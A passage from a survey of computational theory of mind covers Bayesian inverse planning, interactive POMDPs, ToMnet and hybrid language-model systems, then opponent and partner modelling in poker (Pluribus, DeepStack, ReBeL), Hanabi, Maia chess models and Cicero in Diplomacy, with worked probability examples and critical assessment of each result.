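In the first experiment, 16 people watched 73 short animations that varied the trucks, the building, the starting point and the path. They rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had initially thought was in the far spot. Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with their full model and with three simpler ones. "True belief" assumes the student always knows where the trucks are. "No cost" assumes he doesn't mind how far he walks. "Motion cues" predicts the ratings directly from features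 such as movement towards a truck, without representing mental states.

In the second experiment, 176 people saw a man's path past three hidden food carts and had to work out where each cart was. They knew he preferred Afghani food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed. In one scenario he looks at the north spot, goes to the west spot, and returns north to eat. If the north cart had been Afghani and open, he would not have left. If the west cart had been Colombian, he would have gone on to check the east. The best explanation is that he saw Burmese food in the north and found the Afghani cart closed in the west. Participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, as did the model.

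The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no relation.

| Model | Desires (experiment 1) | Beliefs (experiment 1) | Cart locations (experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| True belief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| No cost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

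The "true belief" model has the same flaw as the observer's assumption that Ben knew where his key was. It cannot represent the student's false belief, and it also predicts his desires less well. The "no cost" model fails because walking past the Korean truck is evidence of a strong preference for something else only if the walk is a nuisance.

The evidence for the full model is weaker than the table suggests, for both beliefs and desires. Motion cues predicted people's belief ratings about as well as the full model did. However, the cues' predictions fell into two clusters while people's ratings were more graded, and the cue weights had to be refitted for each experiment. For desires, the 73 animations fall into seven types, such as "checks the far spot and turns back". Within a type, the full model's predictions had almost no relation to people's ratings, so the high overall correlation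 comes from differences between the seven types. The second experiment is more convincing, because its participants never rated a mental state and the full model still did much better than motion cues.

Baker and colleagues claim that people's conclusions about beliefs and desires depend on each other as the formula requires, but not that people carry out this calculation step by step. They suggest that people might reach these conclusions by alternating between inferring beliefs and inferring desires. They also point out that people may assume that someone is rational even when that person is not.

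The model satisfies most of the previous section's demanding definition of theory of mind, because it represents beliefs that can be false and combines them with any set of desires. It may still share a weakness with minimal theory of mind. It represents beliefs as probabilities over possible arrangements of trucks, and these arrangements don't include how someone thinks of a truck. Baker and colleagues leave open whether such models could handle a man who thinks the evening star is more beautiful than the morning star. The two are the same planet, so he makes the same kind of mistake as Mitch does about Charly and Samantha. A programmer could add possible worlds in which the two names refer to different things, but would have to know in advance which identities someone might get wrong.

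### Agents that model each other

The student ignores the person watching him, but people who interact often pay attention to each other, and each then has to consider what the other thinks. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extends the mathematics to this case.

The interactive POMDP extends the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard description of a single agent that cannot see everything. A POMDP lists the possible states of the world, the agent's actions and their effects, what the agent can observe, and how much it values each outcome. In an interactive POMDP, each state combines the physical facts with a model of the other agent. The agent assigns probabilities to these combined states and updates them after each action and observation.

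The model of the other agent can be subintentional or intentional. A subintentional model predicts actions without attributing reasons, for instance by assuming that the other agent chooses at random or takes each action with a fixed frequency. An intentional model attributes beliefs, preferences and rational choice to the agent. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare using an intentional model to taking Dennett's intentional stance.

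One example is a game with two doors. One door hides a tiger and the other a prize. A player who opens the tiger's door loses 100 points, and one who opens the prize door gains 10. On each turn, a player can open a door or give up one point to listen for a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. If anyone opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door for the next turn. Players also hear fairly reliable creaks when someone else opens a door.

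Suppose Ann and Ben are playing, and Ann assumes that Ben ignores her and looks only one turn ahead. His best move is to listen until he is more than 90% sure where the tiger is, and then open a door. One growl makes him 85% sure, so he will listen again. Two growls from the same side make him 97% sure, so he will open a door. The first two growls come from the same side about 75% of the time, so Ann can expect Ben to listen for two turns and then, with a probability of about 0.75, open a door on the third. If he does, what she has heard about the tiger becomes useless. An ordinary POMDP would treat Ben as background noise, with each door having, for example, a 10% chance of opening on every turn. Ann would then not know that her information stays good for two turns and is probably useless after the third.

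Ben might also be thinking about Ann. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build these nested models in levels, starting with level-0 agents, which have beliefs only about the physical world. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents, as Ann does about Ben, and a level-2 agent has beliefs about level-1 agents. In the terms of false-belief tests, a level-1 agent attributes first-order beliefs ("Ben thinks the tiger is on the left") and a level-2 agent attributes second-order ones ("Ben thinks that Ann thinks the tiger is on the left").

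A program can finish its calculation only if the nesting stops somewhere. To predict Ben, Ann's program must compute his choice, which depends on his prediction of her choice, which depends on her prediction of his. The chain ends only at a model that refers to no other agent. A perfectly optimal agent faces a deeper obstacle, because it would have to model the other agent modelling it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this self-reference to the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it for every case. An agent that stops at a fixed level of nesting can therefore fail to predict an opponent who reasons more deeply.

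Each extra level multiplies the computation required. If an agent considers M possible models at each level, reasoning at level *l* requires solving on the order of M to the power *l* ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about ten problems at level 1 and a thousand at level 3. Even a single POMDP is hard to solve. For a fixed number of turns, no known algorithm runs in a manageable time in the worst case, and for an unlimited number, no algorithm can solve every case.

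Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduced part of the computation by tracking a random sample of possible beliefs at each level instead of all of them. The number of possible plans also grows quickly, and sampling beliefs does not reduce it. The same growth appears in SymbolicToM, a method for language models that stores a separate graph of what each character believes, what each believes about the others, and so on. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, note that its memory use grows exponentially with the order of belief. People's difficulty beyond a few layers is consistent with these computational demands, but the mathematics does not show that the demands cause it.

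### Learning to infer mental states: ToMnet and its successors

In all of these models, a researcher writes down in advance how agents see, update their beliefs and plan. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) asked whether a neural network could learn this by watching agents behave. Their early system, ToMnet, is far smaller than current language models, but later work still builds on its design.

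ToMnet has three parts. The character net summarises an agent's behaviour in past episodes as a list of numbers, which can capture preferences such as the agent's favourite object. The mental-state net does the same for the current episode so far. The prediction net combines both summaries with the current state of the world and predicts what the agent will do next. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained all three together on many agents, so that ToMnet would learn what agents have in common and how to adjust quickly to a new one.

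One version of the Sally and Anne test used artificial agents that moved around a grid and could see only two squares in each direction. Each agent preferred one of four objects but had to reach a star before collecting it. In the test, an agent saw its preferred object and then walked away to the star. When it got there, the objects sometimes swapped places. If the star was close to the object, the agent saw the swap and became much less likely to turn back. If the star was farther away, the agent missed the swap and headed for the old location, as Sally does.

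ToMnet received the whole grid as input, including swaps that the agent could not see, but it still predicted that agents would return to the old location after a distant swap and change course after a nearby one. It did so even when its training data contained no swaps, so it could not have just memorised how agents respond to them. However, swaps just outside an agent's view changed ToMnet's predictions somewhat, although they did not affect the agent's next move.

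The ToMnet result is good evidence that a network can learn to separate what is true from what an agent has seen, but weaker evidence that it has anything like a concept of belief. The network could pass by tracking registration, meaning where the agent last encountered the object, because the agent returns there. Even learning the statistical regularity that distant changes rarely affect what an agent does next would explain much of the result, and would probably produce the blurred boundary. However, ToMnet also worked with agents that could see different distances, and it had to use each agent's past behaviour to infer how far that agent could see, which supports a richer interpretation.

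Rabinowitz and colleagues then trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict those reports. They doubted that this method would work outside a simulation, because nobody can give a network a true record of what people believe. ToMnet always saw the entire grid, so it never had to work out what an agent knew that ToMnet itself did not. Phillips and Norby consider that ability central to theory of mind.

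ToMnet's summaries are lists of numbers with no guaranteed meaning, so nobody can change an agent's belief in the model and see what would follow. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a network that summarises a simulated pedestrian in two readable lists, one of how much he likes each of 24 places and one of which places he believes are open. The network predicts his destination from these lists and his path so far. All the places are open, but some pedestrians believe that a few are closed.

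Given half of a pedestrian's path, the network predicted the right destination 36% of the time, compared with 35% for inverse planning that used the simulator's own rule for how pedestrians move. At the end of the path, inverse planning reached 93% and the network 56%. When Doering and colleagues edited the belief list to mark the true destination as closed, the predicted probability of that destination reliably fell, as it should.

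The belief list was not very accurate. It scored 33% at identifying places that pedestrians wrongly believed were closed, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. A version of the network without a belief component predicted destinations about equally well, so the belief list makes the network's inferences easier to inspect but adds little to its predictions. The simulation also avoids the hardest part of the drawer problem. The network infers that someone thinks a café is closed when he used to go there and has stopped. A real person might have stopped because he no longer likes the coffee, but the simulated pedestrians' preferences never change. As with ToMnet's belief predictions, training requires the simulator to provide the pedestrians' actual beliefs.

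### Combining language models with inverse planning

Inverse planning gives clear answers but needs someone to write the planner and list the possible beliefs and goals. Language models can read an ordinary description of a scene and suggest what people in it might want, but their answers may not follow from a consistent set of probabilities. Hybrid systems use a language model to set up the problem and Bayes' rule to solve it.

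*AutoToM* (2025) is a system of this kind. Given a story and a question, it proposes a model of which variables matter, such as the character's goal, belief and percept, and how they affect each other. It then runs inverse planning on that model, revising it and trying again if necessary. For the story about Ben, the language model would supply the three explanations and the estimates that a person wrote into the table above. A question about what Ann thinks Ben wants would need a model with two agents.

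A researcher can inspect each number, but the answer is only as good as the estimates. If the language model put the chance of Ben opening the drawer while thinking the key was in his bag at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the posteriors would change from 0.62, 0.07 and 0.31 to 0.49, 0.27 and 0.24. Nothing in the Bayes' rule calculation would show that the estimate was wrong. An explanation that the language model never proposes gets no probability.

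Researchers test such systems on questions about simulated households, and Chen and colleagues describe two of these tests. In MMToM-QA, the system receives video and text about one person looking for objects and answers questions about that person's goals and beliefs. MuMA-ToM involves two people and includes questions about what one believes the other is trying to do. Both tests have clear settings and a few possible answers, which suits inverse planning. Chen and colleagues caution that results from synthetic videos of homes may not carry over to real homes.

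A related approach works in the other direction, predicting actions from beliefs and goals. *World models that ignore human beliefs predict the wrong actions* (gen-ai.news, 2026) describes "Mental World Modeling", which adds beliefs, desires and intentions to models that simulate how a physical scene will develop. According to this summary, weaker language models that used the method predicted people's actions better than stronger ones that did not. The summary gives no figures, so this is slight evidence. It also reports, plausibly, that the hardest part was tracking how events change beliefs and how beliefs then change events. These correspond to the steps from percept to new belief and from new belief to action in Baker and colleagues' formula.

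### Where the observer appears in the equations

We can use the formulas to check whether attributing beliefs and goals requires the observer to represent itself. The table lists every term in the inverse-planning calculation, with Ben as the person observed and Ann as a bystander.

| Term | What it represents | Whom or what it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What Ben does | Ben |
| Desires, or goal | How much Ben values each outcome, including the cost of effort | Ben |
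| Old belief | What Ben thought before he looked | Ben |
| Percept | What Ben can see from where he is | Ben |
| New belief | What Ben thinks after he has looked | Ben |
| Situation | Where Ben and the objects really are | The world |
| β | How reliably Ben chooses the best action | Ben |

None of these terms represents Ann. She calculates the probabilities, but they concern Ben and the room. The calculation still keeps her view of the facts separate from his. If she knows that the key is in the bag, that fact goes into the term for the situation, and Ben's mistaken idea goes into the term for his belief. She does not need another term to record that the first is her own view. ToMnet likewise received the grid and the agent's movements as input, but no description of itself.

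When Ann plays the tiger game, she is no longer a bystander, and the update she makes after each turn has more terms.

| Term in Ann's update | What it represents |
|---|---|
| Previous probabilities | How likely Ann thought each combination of tiger location and model of Ben was |
| P(Ben's action \| his model) | What Ben would do, given his beliefs and preferences |
| P(new state \| old state, both actions) | How the tiger's location changes |
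| P(Ann's observation \| new state, both actions) | How likely Ann was to hear what she heard |
| P(Ben's observation \| new state, both actions) | What Ben is likely to have heard |
| Ben's belief update | How his beliefs change after he hears it |
| Normalising constant | A number that makes the results add up to one |

Ann's own action and observation now appear, because opening a door moves the tiger and what she hears is her evidence. An agent alone with the tiger would need both too, so Ann needs them because she is taking part in the game, not because she attributes a mind to Ben. As long as she assumes that Ben ignores her, the beliefs she attributes to him concern only the tiger.

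That changes if Ben has beliefs about Ann as well as the tiger, because she then has to represent his model of her to predict him. Suppose he has hidden her birthday present in the drawer and will open the drawer only if he thinks she is asleep on the sofa. To explain why he tiptoes past her, Ann must take into account his belief that she is asleep. She therefore appears in her own calculation, but as one more agent, described by what Ben thinks of her. That description can be false, since she may be lying awake with her eyes closed. If their daughter were on the sofa instead, Ann would predict Ben in the same terms, with the daughter's name in place of her own.

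The equations support the claim that an observer needs an entry for itself in its model when the agent it is predicting has beliefs about it. Some philosophers make a stronger claim, arguing from this kind of mutual modelling that theory of mind requires a self. But Ann can predict Ben while treating the entry for herself like the entry for anyone else. She needs to know that the entry refers to her if she wants to act on it, for example by keeping her eyes closed so that Ben will go on thinking she is asleep.

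## Game-playing programs that model their opponents

Ann hides that she is awake by using what she knows about Ben. A program playing a game against him can instead use equilibrium play, which means following a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Such a strategy does acceptably well however Ben plays, and the program can compute it without studying him. Another approach is exploitation, in which the program builds an opponent model, a stored estimate of how a particular opponent or kind of opponent behaves, and plays whatever earns the most against it. Either approach can win, so a program's victories do not show whether it represents anything about the other player.

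### A worked example from poker

Suppose Ann and Ben play a simple version of poker with 1 unit already in the pot. Ben gets an unbeatable hand half the time and a worthless one otherwise. Ann's hand beats only the worthless one. Ben can bet 1 unit, which he always does when his hand is unbeatable. If he bets, Ann either folds and gives up the pot, or calls by putting in 1 unit of her own. If he does not bet, they show their hands and the better hand wins the pot.

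Let q be the share of Ben's bets that are bluffs. When Ann calls a bluff, she wins 2 units, the pot and his bet. When she calls an unbeatable hand, she loses 1. Her expected gain from calling instead of folding is therefore

2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1

If Ben bluffs with half of his worthless hands, q is 1/3 and her gain from calling is 0, so she does equally well by calling or folding. If he bluffs with all of them, q is 1/2 and she gains 0.5 each time she calls.

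Ann's equilibrium strategy is to call half of Ben's bets at random. A bluff risks 1 unit to win 1, so if she calls half the time, he gains nothing by bluffing more or less often. The table shows her average winnings per hand.

| Ann's strategy | Ben never bluffs (q = 0) | Ben bluffs with half his worthless hands (q = 1/3) | Ben bluffs with all of them (q = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call half of his bets | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
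| Always call | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always fold | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Calling half the time earns Ann 0.25 whatever Ben does. If she knows he bluffs with every worthless hand, she can double that by always calling, but she earns nothing if he notices and stops bluffing.

Ann needs only one number, q, to model Ben, and she can estimate it from past hands, though the estimate takes time to become reliable. If Ben has bet 20 times and 10 of the bets were bluffs, her best guess for q is 1/2, but a player who bluffed at the equilibrium rate would still produce 10 or more bluffs about 9% of the time. Ann also sees Ben's cards only when she calls, so she learns less if she folds often.

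Her estimate of q is useful, but it is not much of a theory of mind. It records how often Ben does something, not what he believes or wants, and it would work just as well for a slot machine that paid out half the time. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call this a subintentional model.

### Learning an opponent's strategy

Real poker has far too many situations for one number to cover. Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, a paper whose newest references date from 2004, described an opponent by a complete strategy, which gives the probability of folding, calling or raising in every situation and with every hand. Their program starts with a prior over possible strategies and updates it after each hand using Bayes' rule:

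P(strategy | hands seen) ∝ P(strategy) × P(first hand | strategy) × P(second hand | strategy) × …

In the simple game, suppose Ann thinks it equally likely that Ben bluffs with half his worthless hands or with all of them. He bets, she calls, and he turns over a worthless hand. A player who bluffs with half his worthless hands would get a worthless hand and bet it 25% of the time, and a player who bluffs with all of them would do so 50% of the time, so she should now be 67% sure that Ben bluffs with all of them. If she had folded, she would have seen only that he bet. The first kind of player bets 75% of the time and the second always bets, so she would be only 57% sure. Southey and colleagues handle folded hands in the same way, by adding up the probabilities of all the cards the opponent could have held.

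The program played Texas hold'em and Leduc hold'em, a small game with a six-card deck. It drew 1,000 candidate strategies from its prior and then played an opponent for 200 hands. In Leduc hold'em, one candidate dominated the posterior within 20 hands, and the program beat its opponents by more than either an equilibrium player or Vexbot, an earlier opponent-modelling program, did. In Texas hold'em, it did about as well as Vexbot, with a small advantage late in the run.

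The experiments favoured the method, because the experimenters drew the opponents from the same prior that the program started with, and the opponents never changed their strategies. Southey and colleagues call the first condition the best case for their method and the second unrealistic. They also found a flaw in Vexbot that follows from the problem of folded hands. Vexbot could come to predict that its opponent always had a winning hand, and then fold so often that it never saw the cards that would have corrected the prediction.

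The Texas hold'em prior contains something closer to theory of mind. An expert reduced each strategy to five numbers, including how strong a hand the player needs to start betting and how often the player bluffs compared with the equilibrium rate. The program uses five numbers for the opponent and another five for the opponent's model of how the program plays. It therefore represents both how the opponent plays and how the opponent expects it to play, which may be wrong. The second set is the program's entry for itself, like the one Ann needed to explain why Ben tiptoed past her, but it covers only how the opponent expects the program to bet.

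### Strong poker without studying the opponent

The programs that later beat professional players did not use opponent models of this kind. Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus, a program for six-player Texas hold'em, uses a fixed strategy that does not adapt to its opponents (*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, 2019).

Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, starting from random play and using no human games. It used a form of counterfactual regret minimisation. After each simulated hand, the program calculates how much better or worse each alternative to its decisions would have done. It adds the difference to a running total for that alternative, called its regret, and then chooses actions with high regret more often. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy approaches an equilibrium. A player using an equilibrium strategy will not lose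 in the long run unless the rules favour the opponent. There is no such guarantee with six players, so Brown and Sandholm judged Pluribus by whether it beat people.

In one experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, each of whom had won more than a million dollars at poker. It won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.025. (The big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing any cards.) In another experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won an average of 0.032 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.015. Both results were statistically significant, though the margins are uncertain. In the first experiment, every player kept the same alias throughout so that the professionals could learn each other's habits, but Pluribus had no information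 about who the players were.

Brown and Sandholm give two reasons for not exploiting opponents. First, a player who departs from equilibrium to exploit someone can also be exploited, as a poker player who always calls can be. Second, except in small games, existing methods needed too many hands to find an opponent's weaknesses as well as people do. They note that people have learned to beat programs that had defeated top players of the video games StarCraft 2 and Dota 2, and suggest that this may be because those programs' training did not guarantee an equilibrium.

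Pluribus takes into account that its opponents cannot see its cards. If it bet only with its best hands, they would learn to fold whenever it bet. It therefore calculates how likely it would be to have reached the current situation with each hand it could hold, plans for all those hands together, and then follows the plan for the hand it actually has. This separates what Pluribus knows from what the other players can know, as Quesque and Rossetti's nonmerging criterion requires. But Pluribus does this for a generic observer of its bets, not for any particular person at the table.

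#### What DeepStack and ReBeL represent about hidden cards

The mathematician John von Neumann thought poker resembled real life because it involves "asking yourself what is the other man going to think I mean to do". Two programs for two-player poker approach this in different ways. DeepStack (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) beat professionals in a study of 44,000 hands. It recalculates its strategy before each action and stores two lists between decisions. One gives the probability that DeepStack would hold each possible hand, given how it has played. The other gives the amount the opponent could expect to win from this point with each hand they might hold.

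DeepStack, a poker program, keeps one list of how likely it is to hold each possible hand, given its own play so far, and another of how much the opponent could expect to win with each hand. Neither list changes when the opponent bets, and DeepStack stores no estimate of which hand the opponent has. It doesn't need one because it looks for a strategy that limits what the opponent can win with any hand. When it looks ahead, it does use probabilities for both players' cards, but it gets them from strategies it calculates for both sides, not from how the person has been playing.

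ReBeL (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) represents the opponent's cards more directly. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, the paper that introduced it, explains the idea with a game in which two players each get one card from a deck of 52. In a modified version, the players cannot see their own cards. On each turn, a player announces how likely he would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card, and a referee who can see his card picks an action with those probabilities. Everyone can then use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each player is to hold each card. These 104 probabilities, together with what has happened in public, make up what the paper calls a public belief state. The paper shows that the modified game is strategically identical to the ordinary one.

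Ann and Ben's game shows what such a belief consists of. At equilibrium, Ben bets with all his unbeatable hands and half his worthless ones. Before he bets, the probability that his hand is worthless is 1/2. After he bets, it is 0.25/0.75, or 1/3, which is the equilibrium value of q. As long as Ben plays the equilibrium strategy, a belief about his hidden card is therefore the same number as a prediction of how often his bets are bluffs. If he bluffs with every worthless hand, the true probability after a bet is 1/2, but a program that assumes equilibrium play would still calculate 1/3.

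In training, ReBeL plays against itself, so it knows both players' strategies. It doesn't know a human opponent's strategy, and Brown and colleagues show why it can't simply assume one. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where rounds involving scissors count double, the equilibrium is to play rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. Suppose a program calculates that its opponent will play rock 40.01% of the time and paper 39.99%. Its best reply is to play paper every time, but an opponent who foresaw this could win by playing scissors every time. ReBeL avoids this problem by picking a random step of its own calculation and assuming that everyone is following the strategies from that step. On average, this amounts to playing an equilibrium. ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a leading professional, by 165 ± 69 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands.

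ReBeL treats its opponent as someone who has seen a card that ReBeL has not and who acts on that information. This is closer to Phillips and Norby's knowledge tracking than to the Sally and Anne task. ReBeL's calculations assume that each player knows the other's strategy, so they do not represent an opponent who is wrong about how ReBeL plays. Even a bluff does not depend on a false belief. At equilibrium, Ann knows that one in three of Ben's bets is a bluff, and his bluffing works because knowing this does not help her.

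### Working out why a partner gave a hint

An equilibrium strategy protects a poker player from any opponent, but it gives no such protection when players must cooperate. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left or if both keep right, but they will crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right. For this reason, *The Hanabi Challenge* proposed a cooperative card game as a test of theory of mind.

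In Hanabi, two to five players try to build a stack in each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each can see everyone's cards except her own. On her turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend one of a limited supply of tokens on a hint. A hint points out all the cards of one colour or one number in another player's hand. There are too few tokens to describe every card, so players have to learn something from a partner's choice of hint.

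Suppose Ben tells Ann that one of her cards is red, and the group needs a red 1. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so if Ann can see no other red cards, the card has a 30% chance of being a 1 based on its color alone. But Ben must have had a reason to mention it. If he would always mention a red 1 but would mention any other red card only 20% of the time, the probability rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 68%. This is inverse planning again, with Ben's hint as the action and what he sees in Ann's hand as the percept.

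*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes a more sophisticated move called the finesse. Ann tells Cara that one of Cara's cards is a 2. It is the red 2, which Cara cannot play until someone plays the red 1. The white 2 would be playable, so Cara will wrongly conclude that her card is the white 2 and plan to play it. Ben, who plays before Cara, can see her card and realises that she is about to make a mistake. He concludes that the only sensible explanation for Ann's hint is that he is holding the red 1 himself, probably as his newest card. He plays it without seeing it, and Cara's red 2 then succeeds, so Ann has got two cards played for one token.

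To plan this move, Ann must predict what Cara will do given Cara's false belief about her own card. Tracking registration would not be enough, because it covers where Cara last encountered a card, not what colour she thinks it is. Ann must also expect Ben to work out Cara's belief, so she has to track a second-order belief. Reasoning through the move this way requires most of what the full definition of theory of mind includes. A team could instead memorise the move as a convention, and then a player would only need to follow the rule.

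#### Programs that explain a partner's action

*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that interprets hints in a similar way to Ann. It keeps a public belief, a probability for each hidden card based only on what every player knows. When a partner acts, the program samples possible hands from this belief and keeps only those for which the partner's strategy would have produced that action. If the partner says "red" and would do so only for a playable card, the program discards every hand in which that card is unplayable. This left 40% less uncertainty about the cards than using only the literal content of the hints.

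In two-player Hanabi, the Bayesian Action Decoder scored an average of 24.17 out of 25 in its designers' tests and 23.92 in Bard and colleagues' comparison. The next best learning program in that comparison, which did not calculate beliefs explicitly, scored 22.73 after 20 billion training steps. Bard and colleagues consider this suggestive evidence that tracking beliefs helps, but note that the Bayesian Action Decoder had been tested only on Hanabi and one toy game.

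The calculation depends on the strong assumption that the partners share both a strategy and the sequence of random numbers they use to choose from it, so each can work out exactly what the other would have done with any hand. They don't need nested models, because there is only one public belief and both can compute it.

#### High scores without theory of mind

Some of the highest scores come from a program called WTFWThat, which uses a code instead of reasoning about intentions. The code works like a logic puzzle about coloured hats. Suppose Ann wants to recommend actions to both Ben and Cara, and the possible actions are numbered from 0 to 7. The right action is number 3 for Ben and number 6 for Cara. Ann adds these to get 9, subtracts 8, and gives the hint that the players have agreed will mean 1. Ben can see Cara's cards, so he knows that her number is 6. Only 3 added to 6 would leave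 1, so his own number must be 3. WTFWThat uses a similar code to convey information about cards, and it averaged 24.89 points in five-player games.

Pairing a program with unfamiliar partners is therefore a better test than pairing it with copies of itself. Bard and colleagues trained ten copies of one learning program separately, and each scored 20 or more when partnered with itself. When the copies were paired with each other, scores fell sharply because they had learned different conventions, and some scored almost nothing with any partner but themselves. One copy used colour hints to mean that the partner's fourth card was safe to discard, while another used them to show which card to play. When the researchers paired a learning program with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules, SmartBot crashed because its partner made moves that those rules treated as impossible.

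Human beginners do better than this in their first game. According to Bard and colleagues, they point out playable cards straight away, and their partners confidently play cards that they can only partly identify. The copies failed because each had learned what hints meant in its own team. What each had learned was a behaviour rule in Povinelli and Vonk's sense, and it did not work with a partner who had the same aim but expressed it differently.

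#### Controlling how much a program reads into a hint

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, found a way to measure how far a program can get without interpreting its partner. At the first level, their program treats its partner's past actions as random. A random player who says "red" reveals only that the card is red, so the program infers nothing from its partner's choice to mention it. However, it assumes that its partner will play sensibly in future, so giving useful hints still helps it score. The program averaged 20.92 points with copies of itself, about three fewer than the Bayesian Action Decoder. This suggests that most of the score in Hanabi depends on literal information and good planning, though the comparison is rough because the two programs also learned in different ways.

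The second-level program interprets its partner's actions as those of a first-level program. If the partner avoids a move that looks good, the program infers that the partner has information that counts against it. Each higher level likewise interprets its partner as a program one level below. Hu and colleagues found that the first-level program cooperated better than earlier methods with a program trained to imitate people, and that higher levels did better still. Separately trained copies also worked well together, because the method in principle leads every copy to the same strategy. These results are good evidence that interpreting a partner's choices helps when the interpretation does not depend on arbitrary conventions.

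### Models of human chess players

Chess programs have played better than any human for years, but playing strength does not make them good at predicting human moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) trained a family of neural networks called Maia on human games, one for each band of playing strength between ratings of 1100 and 1900. Given a position, each network predicts the move that a person of that strength would make. Maia's best reported accuracy was just over 52%. Within that range of ratings, every version of Maia predicted human moves better than every version of Stockfish and Leela, two much stronger programs.

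A later version, Maia-2, uses one network for all skill levels. It represents a player's rating as an embedding, a list of numbers that adjusts the network's predictions. *Amadeus* (2026) reports 57.1% accuracy for the most recent version, Maia-3, although the tests may not have used the same positions.

Other networks model one person rather than a kind of player. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (Kleinberg and Anderson, 2020) adapted the approach to individual players' games. The resulting models could also identify who had played a given set of moves, so they must have captured something that distinguishes a player from others of similar strength. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) models individuals more efficiently by giving each person their own embedding, starting from those Maia-2 learned for skill levels.

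*Amadeus* tests whether such models still work when two of them interact. It sets aside all the games that a group of players have played against each other, builds a model of each player from other games, and has the models play each other. It then compares these artificial games with the real ones. This is a harder test than predicting single moves, because a small error early in a game leads to positions that the real players would never have reached.

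Chess players can see the whole board, but they can still have false beliefs about what will happen next. Suppose Ben overlooks Ann's bishop and moves his knight to a square he wrongly thinks is safe. Maia may well predict the mistake, since many players of his strength would make it, but it represents only the probability of the move, not the belief that led to it. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) criticises Maia for not explicitly modelling the thinking behind people's decisions.

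The difference would matter if Ben were playing his young daughter and wanted to lose without her noticing. Someone who knew what he had overlooked and what he wanted could make a new prediction, but Maia would still predict the moves of a person trying to win. It can represent how players differ, but it has no separate representations of belief and desire to recombine for a new situation.

### Cicero and negotiation in Diplomacy

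In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, write their orders in secret, and reveal them all at once. Few attacks succeed without another player's support, and promises aren't binding. Players therefore have to judge what others intend as well as what they say.

Meta's researchers introduced Cicero in 2022 as a program that could play the game in ordinary English. It begins by predicting every player's moves from the state of the board and the conversation so far. A planning procedure then adjusts these predictions, allowing for each player's interest in winning but keeping the moves close to what people usually do. In simplified form, the probability of each action is

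P(action) ∝ P(a person would choose it) × exp(expected value / λ)

λ sets how closely the plan follows human habits. Suppose people in a certain position attack 20% of the time, and attacking is worth 1 more than holding back. With λ at 0.5, the plan attacks about 65% of the time. With a very large λ, the figure stays near 20%. The formula resembles the one for an imperfectly rational planner in the previous section, but adds an estimate of what people tend to do. A program that assumed everyone played perfectly would misjudge its human allies.

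The plan gives Cicero one set of moves for itself and another for the player it is talking to. Its language model writes messages based on both sets, and filters remove messages that make no sense or would damage the plan. If Cicero intends to move into Belgium with England's support, it asks England for that support. As new messages arrive, Cicero predicts and plans again.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its average score was more than double that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. These results are impressive evidence that the whole system works, but they do not show which part was responsible, because good tactics could win many games even if the conversation contributed little.

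Later work suggests that this is a large part of the explanation. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirms that Cicero wins most games but concludes that it has not mastered communication and persuasion. According to the paper, mastery would require a program to keep its actions consistent with what it says, discuss long-term alliances as well as immediate tactics, and use conversation to persuade, deceive and negotiate. The paper also lists understanding relationships and withstanding other players' deceptions among the things that people still did better than AI at the time.

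Cicero comes closer than Maia to representing intentions. It predicts each player's moves, revises the prediction in response to what the player says, and uses it to choose its own moves. But the prediction is a list of moves without the reasons for them. England might support Cicero out of fear of France, or to win its trust before betraying it, and the list for this turn would be the same either way. A player who could tell these motives apart would be better prepared for later turns. This limitation may be one reason Cicero's tactics were stronger than its diplomacy.

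### Language models in multiplayer games

Researchers have since begun to enter general-purpose language models in similar games, without building a planning procedure for each game. *MindGames* (2026), which describes a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, argues that short written stories cannot test the sustained reasoning that real interactions demand. In the competition's games, players must attribute beliefs to others when some information is hidden.

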